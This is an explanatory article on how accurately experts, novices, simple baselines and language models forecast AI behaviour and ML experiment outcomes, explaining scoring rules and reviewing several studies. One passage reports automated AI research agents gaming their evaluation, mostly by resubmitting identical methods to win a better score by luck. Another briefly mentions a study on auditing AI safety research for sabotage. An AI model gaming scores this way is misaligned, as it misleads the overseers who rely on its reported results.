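# How well machine-learning experts predict what AI systems will do, compared with novices and simple baselines

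## What counts as predicting a model's behavior, and how predictions are scored

Predicting the behavior of an AI system means stating in advance what it will do, such as which answer it will give, how high it will score on a test, or how further training will change it. People who work in machine learning, the building of systems that learn from data, routinely make such predictions but rarely write them down. A researcher with limited computing time runs the experiment she expects to work and drops the others. A company releases a model partly because its staff expect it to lack certain dangerous abilities. Researchers can test whether such expectations deserve trust by comparing experts' predictions with those of people without experience in the field and with those of a simple rule that requires no understanding of AI.

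In a February 2026 risk report, the AI company Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research to a dangerous degree. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who thought the chance was 1% would give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then followed up with them to clarify. METR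 doubted that staff give well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind, but agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also calls for forecasts. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and they may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts. They must also leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which can be known only if those assessments were scored.

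### Five things to predict

The phrase "predicting a model" covers several tasks, and someone good at one may be poor at another.

| Task | An example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which experiment will work | Will a second model or a larger first model raise this score more? | Running both |
| How a model will answer an input | Will this chatbot get this tax question right? | Asking it |
| What training will do to conduct | Will a model trained to please users start to mislead them? | Training it and testing it |
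| How benchmark scores will move | What will the best score on a fixed set of mathematics problems be next year? | Waiting |
| How AI will affect its users | Will programmers finish sooner with an AI assistant? | A trial with and without it |

A researcher can resolve questions of the first two kinds quickly and collect hundreds of them. Benchmark forecasts take months or years to resolve, and a single period of rapid progress can determine the outcomes of many at once.

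*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which tries to set out the subject formally, defines the target of prediction as a measurable feature of the outcome, such as whether an answer is correct or safe. None of the tasks above requires predicting a model's exact words. The paper's main illustration has six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of the terrain. One car fails on winding roads, so a passenger who knows the route can tell whether to get in. Another car's failures follow no visible pattern. A forecaster who knows only the average will predict a 62.5% chance of success for every trip, which matches the car's overall record but doesn't help a passenger decide whether to take a particular trip.

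The same work defines how unpredictable a system is by the best that a given class of forecasters could do:

Q = the minimum, over all forecasters p in class F, of the expected value of S(p, v)

Here v is the outcome and S is a penalty for error. The class F matters because a system can be unpredictable to people who have only a description of it and fairly predictable to people who have used it for a month. Researchers studying predictability therefore always have to specify who is making the predictions.

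### Forecasters and baselines

Here, an *expert* is a person with research or professional experience in the subject of the forecast, and a *novice* is a forecaster without it, such as a member of the public or a student from another field. Whether someone is an expert therefore depends on the question. A physician, for example, is an expert on how doctors will use a chatbot but may well be a novice on how to train one. Some studies require experts to have published a paper, while others go by job title. *Superforecasters* are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. A *machine predictor* is a language model (a system trained on text to produce text) or a statistical model that forecasts the same outcome as the human forecasters.

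Knowing a subject and estimating probabilities about it are different skills. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit AI researchers with subject knowledge and superforecasters with skill at estimating probabilities. They find no empirical basis for weighting one group against the other on the arrival of human-level AI. They add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long and vague ones. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a questionnaire to measure how far users feel able to predict a system, which is different from how often they are right.

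A *baseline* is a mechanical rule that forecasts without judgment. Four of them recur:

- **Chance** gives 50% to every yes-or-no question, or picks at random between two options.
- **The base rate** gives every question the frequency with which such events usually happen. If one experiment in five improves on its predecessor, the rule gives 20% every time.
- **No-change** assumes that the next value will equal the last one.
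- **Trend extrapolation** continues a line or curve fitted to the past. After yearly scores of 40, 50 and 60, no-change forecasts 60 and a straight trend forecasts 70.

Meteorologists have long used such baselines. *Forecast verification*, a guide that weather researchers maintain, calls the base rate "climatology" and no-change "persistence", and warns that random chance is usually not the best standard of comparison because it is too easy to beat.

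Even a simple no-change rule can be defined in more than one way, and the choice can affect whether a forecaster beats it. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of the research judgment of AI systems, had language models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments from 120 series of runs. Repeating the last score in the series gave an average scaled error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561 (lower is better). A forecaster with an error of 0.58 would beat the first rule but lose to the second.

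### The scoring rules

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the *Brier score*. With N questions, a stated probability p for each, and an outcome y that equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − y)²

On the Brier score, a forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some papers, including *Calibration in Context* (2026), add up the squared errors for every possible outcome. This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so two published scores may not be on the same scale.

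Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by reporting a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability t but reports p, the expected penalty is t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p², which equals t(1 − t) + (p − t)². This is smallest when p equals t. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

The forecaster cannot reduce the first term. In an example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a forecaster who knows that the true chance is exactly 70% still scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average. This error, which remains even for a perfect forecaster, is called a *noise floor*. Machine-learning experiments have one because repeated runs differ. In *TasteVal*, for example, the program that carries out an experiment can turn one description into slightly different versions of the code, which are all correct but give different results.

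A raw Brier score therefore means little alone. If an event happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who says 5% on every question scores 0.0475, which looks superb next to 0.25 and took no insight. The remedy is to measure *skill* against a baseline:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill score of 0 means the predictions were no better than the baseline, 1 means they were perfect, and a negative score means they were worse than the baseline.

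*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the forecaster correctly picks which of the two will do better. Random guessing gives 50% on average. The measure ignores how confident the forecaster was.

*Calibration* measures only how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For forecasts that give a number with a range around it, the equivalent check is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges. Ranges that run from a forecaster's 10th to 90th percentile should contain 80% of outcomes. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, applied this check to AI forecasts of economics studies and found them fairly well calibrated. The ranges were also wider for effects that proved harder to predict. This matters because a forecaster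 could reach 80% coverage by giving extremely wide ranges four times out of five and extremely narrow ones the rest of the time.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to finish a new version of a model, and an expert, a novice and a no-change rule are each used to forecast whether it will pass each of five tests. The old version passed only test A, so the no-change rule gives the new one a 100% chance of passing A and a 0% chance of passing the others. The expert thinks highly of the new training method, and the novice avoids probabilities near 0% or 100%.

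| Test | Expert | Novice | No-change rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 100% | Pass |
| B | 90% | 50% | 0% | Pass |
| C | 70% | 55% | 0% | Fail |
| D | 60% | 45% | 0% | Fail |
| E | 50% | 35% | 0% | Fail |

The Brier scores are:

- Expert: (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.70² + 0.60² + 0.50²) ÷ 5 = 0.2225
- Novice: (0.60² + 0.50² + 0.55² + 0.45² + 0.35²) ÷ 5 = 0.2475
- No-change rule: (0 + 1² + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.2000

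The expert beats the novice, with a skill of 0.10 relative to the novice's score. Both do worse than the no-change rule. Relative to that rule, the expert's skill is 1 − 0.2225 ÷ 0.2000, or −0.11, and the novice's is −0.24.

Predictions can also be scored only on how they order the tests. Two tests ended in a pass and three in a fail, which gives six pairs of one pass and one fail. The expert gave the higher probability to the pass in all six pairs, and the novice did so in three, the number expected from guessing. The no-change rule got three right and tied on three, or 75% if a tie counts as half. The expert was therefore good at telling which tests were within reach, even though, when the probabilities themselves were scored, the expert lost to a rule based only on past results.

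The expert's probabilities were too high, averaging 73% when the model passed 40% of the tests. Subtracting 33 percentage points from each forecast keeps their order the same and lowers the Brier score to 0.1136, much better than the rule's score. This correction relies on knowing the answers, so in practice someone would have to estimate it from the expert's earlier forecasts, which is one more reason to keep them.

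### Ranking well and being calibrated

Statisticians can split the Brier score the same way. *Calibration in Context* gives it as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where discrimination is the ability to tell events from non-events and uncertainty depends only on how variable the outcomes are. The base-rate rule has no miscalibration and no discrimination, while the expert in the example had plenty of both. Measures of ranking don't capture miscalibration at all. One common measure is the ROC area, which equals pairwise accuracy over all pairs of one event and one non-event. *Forecast verification* describes it as insensitive to bias.

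Language models can predict the direction of a change better than its size. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, but no human forecasters, how much each of 269 ideas would change the score on eight machine-learning tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas but was less accurate about size. For an idea that moved the score by two standard deviations, the fitted line put the model's prediction at about 1.2. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes.

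That conclusion needs some care, because a forecaster with partial information should predict less extreme results than those that occur, since nobody can foresee the luck in an extreme result. Calibration instead measures what happened on average for a given prediction, which can be estimated from the study's figures. The fitted line has a slope of 0.61 and explains 49% of the variance, so the slope in the reverse direction is 0.49 divided by 0.61, or about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change therefore averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, which means its forecasts were somewhat too extreme by this measure.

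Whether a forecaster needs to rank outcomes correctly or estimate their size accurately depends on the decision. Someone with 12 ideas and time to run three needs only the ranking, so it does no harm if the forecaster exaggerates every gain equally. Deciding whether a model is safe to release requires accurate estimates, because a panel can rank ten dangers perfectly and still put the worst at 2% when the true figure is 20%.

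### Novices, baselines and luck

Comparing experts with novices tests whether experience gives experts information that other people lack, and comparing them with a baseline tests whether their judgment adds anything to a rule anyone can apply. Experts can pass either test without passing the other. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers' summary of a large 2022 forecasting tournament, reports that experts and superforecasters beat the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat no-change or trend extrapolation. Experts and novices might instead both beat the rule and tie with each other, in which case human judgment would be worth having but there would be no need to pay for an expert's.

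A study that compares experts only with novices doesn't show whether the experts beat a simple baseline, and a study that compares them only with a baseline doesn't show whether they beat novices. Even skilled forecasters can tie with the baseline if the outcomes are too random for skill to help. For example, if each event is an independent toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, always forecasting a 70% chance of heads gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, which is the best any forecaster can expect.

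Luck also affects scores. Someone who chooses between two options 45 times by flipping a fair coin is as likely to get 22 right as 23, about 12% each, although one score is below half and the other above. About 96% of the time, they will get between 16 and 29 right, or 36% to 64%. Wen and colleagues (2025), whom *Predictive Credit* (2026) cites for pairwise predictions of AI research results, compared forecasters on this many pairs of research ideas. A person whose true accuracy is 60% would get 27 of 45 right on average, well within the coin's range. A study needs roughly 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that person from a coin at the usual 5% significance level.

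Skill scores are even less reliable in small samples, because chance also affects the baseline's score in the denominator. If the model in the invented example had passed test C instead of failing it, the expert's Brier score would drop to 0.1425 and the no-change rule's would double to 0.40, raising the expert's skill score from −0.11 to 0.64. The outcomes of real questions are also often correlated. Five tests of the same model may all depend on whether one training method worked, in which case they provide less information than five independent questions would.

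## Predicting which machine-learning experiment will work

Researchers usually have more ideas than they have computing time to test, so they have to guess which ones are worth trying. In the most direct check on those guesses, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues gave the 45 pairs of research ideas mentioned above to 25 researchers and a language model. They report that the model won "by a large margin". It did get more pairs right, but with only 45 pairs the gap could well be luck.

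### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs

Wen and colleagues collected ideas and results from conference papers and paired ideas that address the same problem, such as two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). The forecaster reads a summary of each idea, without any results, and predicts which will do better. The right answer is the idea that won on a majority of the benchmarks. People checked the test pairs and corrected or removed faulty ones, such as those that treated a higher score as better when a lower one was. All the test pairs came from papers published after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the results. The final dataset has 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 for training.

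The experts were researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of machine learning that deals with text, and they judged only NLP pairs. Five researchers covered each of five topics, and their majority vote on each pair counted as the human forecast. They spent about nine minutes on each judgment, or roughly 34 hours in total. The machine predictor was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with a tool that looks up related papers. Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the 6,000 training pairs.

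| Forecaster | Right out of 45 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the researchers | 22 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |
| Best researcher on each topic, picked afterwards | 27 | 60.0% | 45% to 73% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |

Each interval gives the range of true accuracies compatible with the score, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions. All three are nearly 30 percentage points wide.

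Random guessing would also be expected to score 22, but the result doesn't prove that the researchers had no skill. If five people are each right 57% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is right 63% of the time, the top of the researchers' interval. Strong individual skill is harder to reconcile with the result, because if each person were right 65% of the time, the vote would be right 76% of the time. Real researchers read the same papers and probably share many mistakes, so voting helps them less than in these calculations.

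The 60% for the best researcher on each topic is inflated, because the best person was picked after the scores were known. If each topic had nine pairs, the best of five people flipping coins would get about 69% right on average. The researchers presumably agreed with one another more often than coin flips would, which makes the inflation smaller, but 60% is still no sign of unusual talent.

The comparison between the system and the researchers depends on the pairs where they disagreed. The system got seven more pairs right, so it must have been right in at least seven disagreements. If it was right in seven and wrong in none, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If it was right in nine and wrong in two, the figure rises to 6.5%. If the two sides' mistakes were unrelated, the system would have been right in about 15 disagreements and wrong in about 8, and a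 split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The totals are consistent with all three cases, so they don't show that the system is better than the researchers.

The system clearly has some skill. It got 77% right on the full test set, and with 1,585 pairs the margin of error is only about two points. The researchers judged only 45 NLP pairs and got 48.9% right, which should be compared with the system's 64.4% on those same pairs, not with its 77% on the full set.

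Wen and colleagues had no novice group, so the study can't show whether the researchers' experience helped, made no difference or misled them.

### Why the untuned models' scores are hard to read

Language models sometimes favor whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked the models about each pair in both orders and marked a model wrong if its answer changed. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25%, because the model has to be right twice, and always picking the first option scores zero.

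The paper reports that models without fine-tuning, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing. If "random guessing" means 50%, this comparison understates their ability, because a model got credit for a pair only if it answered consistently. For example, a model that answers consistently on 70% of the pairs and is right on 70% of those scores 49%. If it had to commit to one answer on each remaining pair and got half of them right, it would score 64%, about the same as the fine-tuned system on the 45 NLP pairs. The fine-tuned system also had to answer consistently, which makes its score more impressive.

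A larger test raises the same problem. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a set of 11,488 idea pairs from PapersWithCode, a website that collected benchmark results from papers. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, scored 77.1% after fine-tuning, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1%. Small models without fine-tuning scored only 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. They probably gave inconsistent or unusable answers as well as judging poorly. If so, part of the gain from fine-tuning came from learning to give consistent, usable answers rather than learning which ideas work.

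### Would "pick the newer idea" do as well?

Researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old one. If many of the test pairs compare a paper's own method with an older one, someone who knows nothing about machine learning could do well by always choosing the newer method. In a hypothetical case where 60% of the pairs are of this kind and the newer method wins 90% of them, this rule would score 74% with coin flips on the rest, close to the system's 77%. Testing the rule on the actual 1,585 pairs would show how much of the 77% requires judgment about the ideas themselves. The same test would be useful for the pairs that Mule and colleagues used, since the best scores on a benchmark tend to rise over time.

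Wen and colleagues checked whether their system relied on shortcuts. They report that it is robust to recency, which they describe as a bias that people are prone to. In a broader search, a language model compared the ideas the system picked with those it rejected, five pairs at a time, and over 500 rounds proposed 500 possible shortcuts, such as picking the more specialized idea. For each shortcut, they split the test pairs by whether following it would give the right answer. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where the shortcut worked and 68.5% where it failed. It therefore wasn't relying on any one of these shortcuts alone, although it tended to pick ideas that were more complex or more specialized.

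This search could not have found a shortcut that matched the system's 77%, because Wen and colleagues dropped any shortcut that gave the right answer on more than 75% or fewer than 25% of the pairs. They did this to have enough pairs on both sides of each split to make a comparison, and it left 289 of the 500 shortcuts.

The researchers did no better than chance on the 45 NLP pairs. This may mean that no such easy rule existed for those pairs, since people who follow the field should have noticed one. The summaries may also have hidden which idea was newer.

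Unpublished ideas avoid the problem, because nobody has selected them for success. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, half generated by AI and half written by NLP researchers. The system had to predict whether each idea would beat the standard method it was meant to improve on when other researchers carried it out. Excluding ties, it was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 78%. This sample is too small to rule out guessing. Predicting the same outcome every time is also a stronger baseline than a coin flip. If the new ideas lost 21 of the 33 comparisons, always predicting a loss would have matched the system.

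### How ratings changed once researchers carried out the ideas

The unpublished ideas came from an earlier study in which experts rated ideas that had not yet been carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from that study, then compared the ratings from before and after. NLP researchers had written 19 of the 43 ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from AI, scored the results.

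Before anyone ran the experiments, expert reviewers rated the AI ideas' expected effectiveness at an average of 6.00 out of 10 and the human ideas' at 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The experts had expected the AI ideas to lead by 1.17 points, but the AI ideas finished 0.66 points behind. That final gap could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' much larger fall in score than the human ideas' is unlikely to be (p = 0.003). Predicting no difference between the two groups would have been off by 0.66 points, while the experts were off by 1.83.

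Harsher reviewing by the second group does not seem to fully explain the drop in the AI ideas' scores, because it should have lowered the human ideas' scores as well. The human ideas' effectiveness score fell by only 0.05. Their overall score fell more, by 0.63, but the AI ideas' overall score fell by 1.98. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects considered more factors and noticed weaknesses in the AI ideas that earlier reviewers had overlooked.

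The ratings were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between scores before and after the experiments was weak in most cases, and for the AI ideas' "excitement" score it was moderately negative. Some of this weakness comes from noise in the reviews. If half the variation in each set of average scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. The outcome was also measured by expert opinion, although those reviewers could see the experimental results. The study had no novices, so it doesn't show whether experience made the first ratings more accurate.

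In another small test, researchers forecast the main results of six safety experiments (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*). On average, 39.8% of their forecasts were fully correct, 27.6% were partly correct and 32.6% were wrong, even though the forecasters included the person about to run the experiments.

### Predicting how much a change will help

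Picking the better of two ideas doesn't require predicting how much better it is. Two studies from October 2026 asked language models to predict the actual score. Neither collected forecasts from people, so they can't show whether experts would predict more accurately than the models.

Bansal and colleagues used 269 ideas from three language models working on eight small prediction tasks, such as identifying dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. For each task, a model started from a working program of middling quality and proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. Each of these 12 ideas was carried out to measure its effect. Five models, including the three that had written the ideas, predicted the new score from the current program, its score and the proposed code change.

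Bansal and colleagues wanted failures as well as successes, so in half the cases they asked the models for ideas that would lower the score but that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith. When the models tried to raise the score, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. When they tried to lower it, between 15% and 27% of their ideas raised it instead.

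These figures give two baselines for predicting the direction of the change. About 43% of all the ideas improved the score, so always predicting "no improvement" would be right about 57% of the time. Predicting that each idea would have the effect its writer intended, whether to help or to harm, would be right about 74% of the time. The five forecasting models got the direction right for 69% to 82% of the ideas, and two of them scored below 74%. The models were not told the writer's aim, but the text of an idea may well reveal it. Researchers seldom propose changes that they expect to fail, so forecasting real research ideas is probably harder than these percentages suggest.

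| Model | Direction right | R² | Slope of fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

R² is the share of variation that the predictions and outcomes have in common. The slope, discussed above for Opus 5.5, is below 1 for every model.

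The table also allows a comparison with the no-change rule. If the average change is close to zero, the rule's mean squared error equals the variance of the outcomes. As a fraction of that variance, the model's error is

(1 − slope)² + slope² × (1/R² − 1)

For Opus 5.5, the best model, this is 0.39² + 0.61² × 1.04, or about 0.54. Its skill relative to the no-change rule is therefore about 0.46, meaning that its squared error is about 46% lower than the rule's. Kimi K3, the weakest model, has a skill of about 0.08, so it is barely better than predicting no change.

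### Why an R² of 0.49 can be worth 70% of the gain

Bansal and colleagues point out that using a model with an R² of 0.49 to pick the best of several ideas would capture 70% of the available improvement, rather than the half that R² might suggest, because the share captured is the square root of R².

To see why, put the real and predicted gains on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation, r, is √0.49 = 0.7. If both follow a bell curve, ideas with a predicted gain of f have an average real gain of r × f. The highest of 12 random draws from a bell curve averages about 1.63, so with 12 ideas, the model's favorite has an average predicted gain of about 1.63 and an average real gain of about 0.7 × 1.63 = 1.14. A perfect forecaster would pick the idea with the highest real gain, which also averages about 1.63. The ratio of the model's real gain to the perfect forecaster's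 is 0.7, or 70%, for any number of ideas. The same calculation gives 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest model.

The 70% figure has two caveats. Most of the real changes were near zero and a few were very large, so they don't follow a bell curve. Both gains are also measured from the average idea. If the average idea makes the program worse, some of the 1.14 only makes up for that loss.

Researchers also choose among ideas for a single task, and forecasting accuracy within a task varied a lot from one task to another. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on recognizing toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, so its pick would capture about 97% of the best idea's gain on the first task and 62% on the second. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. These figures are rough because each task had only about 36 ideas, but they suggest that a forecaster's accuracy on one task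 is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

Individual predictions could also be badly wrong. On the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra suggested a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, which was supposed to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would drop by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. These three models did worse when they saw only a description of the idea without the code, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

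Each idea was run only once, so part of every measured change may be luck, and the results don't show how high a perfect forecaster's R² would be. In a separate check, two models each carried out the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. This suggests differences in how models write the code matter little, at least on small tasks like these.

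### How close forecasts come to the noise floor

*TasteVal* estimates how much error a perfect forecaster would have. Its 1,173 experiments came from projects in which a person or an AI model tried one experiment after another to raise a score. The forecasting model predicted each experiment's score from its description and from the project's earlier experiments and their scores. Bansal and colleagues' models were not given this kind of history.

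Scores on different tasks use different units, so the study divides each error by the average size of the earlier steps in the same project. Suppose a project has scored 60, 64 and 62. The steps were 4 and 2, with an average of 3. If the next experiment scores 66, then:

- a forecast of 63 is off by 3, for a scaled error of 1.00
- repeating the last score, 62, is off by 4, for a scaled error of 1.33
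- repeating the best score so far, 64, is off by 2, for a scaled error of 0.67

The study caps each scaled error at 2, so that one disastrous experiment can't dominate the average, and then gives the tasks equal weight.

The rule of repeating the last score got 0.608 on this scale. Apart from the effect of the cap, it would have got close to 1 if steps had stayed the same size throughout a project, so the steps in most projects must have become smaller over time. Repeating the best score did better (0.561), probably because researchers go back to their best version after a failed experiment, which makes the last score a poor starting point for the next forecast.

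The researchers estimated the noise floor at 0.211 by running each of 24 experiments nine times with different random starting points. The real floor is higher because this estimate leaves out the differences in code mentioned above.

The latest models closed about half the gap between the last-score rule and the noise floor, which puts their error at around 0.41. They closed only about 43% of the gap when measured from the stronger best-score rule. Their predictions therefore reflect something that neither rule captures, but they still miss much of what is predictable in principle. The error fell by an average of about 0.05 a year after GPT-4 Turbo. If the fitted curve continues, future models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

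In *TasteVal*, 24 people chose experiments but didn't forecast their results. All had research experience directly related to their tasks, and at least two worked on each task. Opus 5.5 matched the best of them using less than half the computing time. The measure used for this comparison began growing much faster in December 2025. Choosing experiments well is indirect evidence of good forecasting, but it also depends on drawing the right conclusions from each result.

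The strongest people had an advantage in that second skill. They began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A researcher who doesn't know how much scores vary by chance will sometimes mistake luck for a real effect, and will then predict the next result less accurately.

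### One idea against many trials

Good intuition matters most when researchers can run only a few experiments. When they can run many, they can instead try many things and keep what works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared the two approaches. The automated researchers were AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, and the goal was to train small models out of bad behaviors such as flattering the user or lying.

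The 28 human participants had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They spent up to eight hours on an idea and submitted a written training method, but they couldn't test it. Chen and colleagues then tested all 30 ideas, which covered seven problems, by training a model three times with each. The automated researchers worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours per problem. They trained a model, saw its score, shared what they had learned and tried again.

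The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and it took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the problems, no human idea scored above zero without reducing the model's general abilities.

This is weaker evidence about the researchers' judgment than it seems, because the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods per problem, while the human result was the best of about four. If the human and automated ideas were equally good on average, with the same spread, the best of all 154 would still be automated about 97% of the time, and the automated side would win all seven problems about 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

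The scoring also penalized untested ideas. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Someone who can run experiments can see which benchmark isn't improving and adjust the method, but someone who only submits a plan has to improve every benchmark on the first try. One researcher, who planned to train a model to stay honest under pressure, described the plan's settings as "starting values to tune".

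That plan was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question, using the model's own honest answers as examples. The best automated method for the problem worked in much the same way, with different refinements. In this case, the expert had picked a promising approach but had no chance to adjust the details.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether automated runs do better when they start from an expert's idea. They gave 30 runs one human idea each and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The agents in both groups had read the same survey of earlier research, so the comparison shows only that the human ideas added little to what the agents could find in the literature. Giving the five agents on a team five different human ideas didn't help either. These agents tried a wider range of methods at first,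 but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts.

When trials are easy to run, researchers can try many methods, which makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. Chen and colleagues caught the automated researchers cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score, and one of these repeats reached the top three for its problem by luck.

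Each trial took about half an hour of training on one processor. Chen and colleagues expect trials to be far slower for problems that appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. They suggest extending the work of Wen and colleagues by training a model to forecast which methods are worth running.

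## Predicting how a model will answer a given question

A model answers a question in seconds, so researchers can collect thousands of predictions about its answers and score them immediately. In the usual test, a person reads a question and either says how likely the model is to get it right or predicts what the model will answer. Some researchers first show the person the model's answer to another question, or its explanation of that answer.

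### A public quiz about GPT-4

In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) asked website visitors how likely GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was to answer each of 28 questions correctly. The questions ranged from naming the capital of France to finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe.

The quiz scored players with *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. As with the Brier score, lower is better. A player who says 50% gets 0.69 whatever happens. A player who is 99% sure gets 0.01 if right and 4.6 if wrong.

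On Carlini's results page, the players' average loss was above 0.69, the loss from answering 50% every time, on 26 of the 28 questions. The exceptions were a question about the capital of France and a calculus exercise. Across all 28 questions, the players' average loss was 1.40, about twice the loss from always answering 50%.

Players may still have known quite a lot about GPT-4, since an average log loss of 1.40 could reflect overconfidence more than ignorance. Log loss penalizes confident wrong answers far more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who is always 99.9% sure and is right on 80% of the questions gets an average log loss of 1.38, but a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The questions were probably also harder to predict than ordinary ones, since Carlini asks readers to suggest questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses".

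The results page compares each player's calibration with everyone else's but doesn't separate players by profession, so the quiz can't show whether experience in machine learning helped.

### How people generalize from one answer to the next

Quiz players had to rely on what they already believed about GPT-4, but people who use a model also learn from its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people who have seen a model answer one question expect it to answer another. They call this the *human generalization function*.

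Vafa and colleagues asked members of the public on the survey site Prolific to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The respondents then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers drew the questions from 79 tasks, in subjects such as law, literature and mathematics, and collected 18,972 examples.

In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those. BERT eventually reached a pairwise accuracy of 81% at predicting whether a pair would do so. A rule based only on whether the model's earlier answer was right got 60%, or 69% if it also used whether both questions came from the same task. People therefore generalize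 in fairly regular ways. According to BERT's predictions, they revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

People can form expectations about a model in consistent ways and still predict its answers wrongly. Respondents who saw a model correctly track which positions soccer players held after a series of swaps became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle. Meta's Llama-2 70B solved the first puzzle but failed the second.

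### Are stronger models harder to predict?

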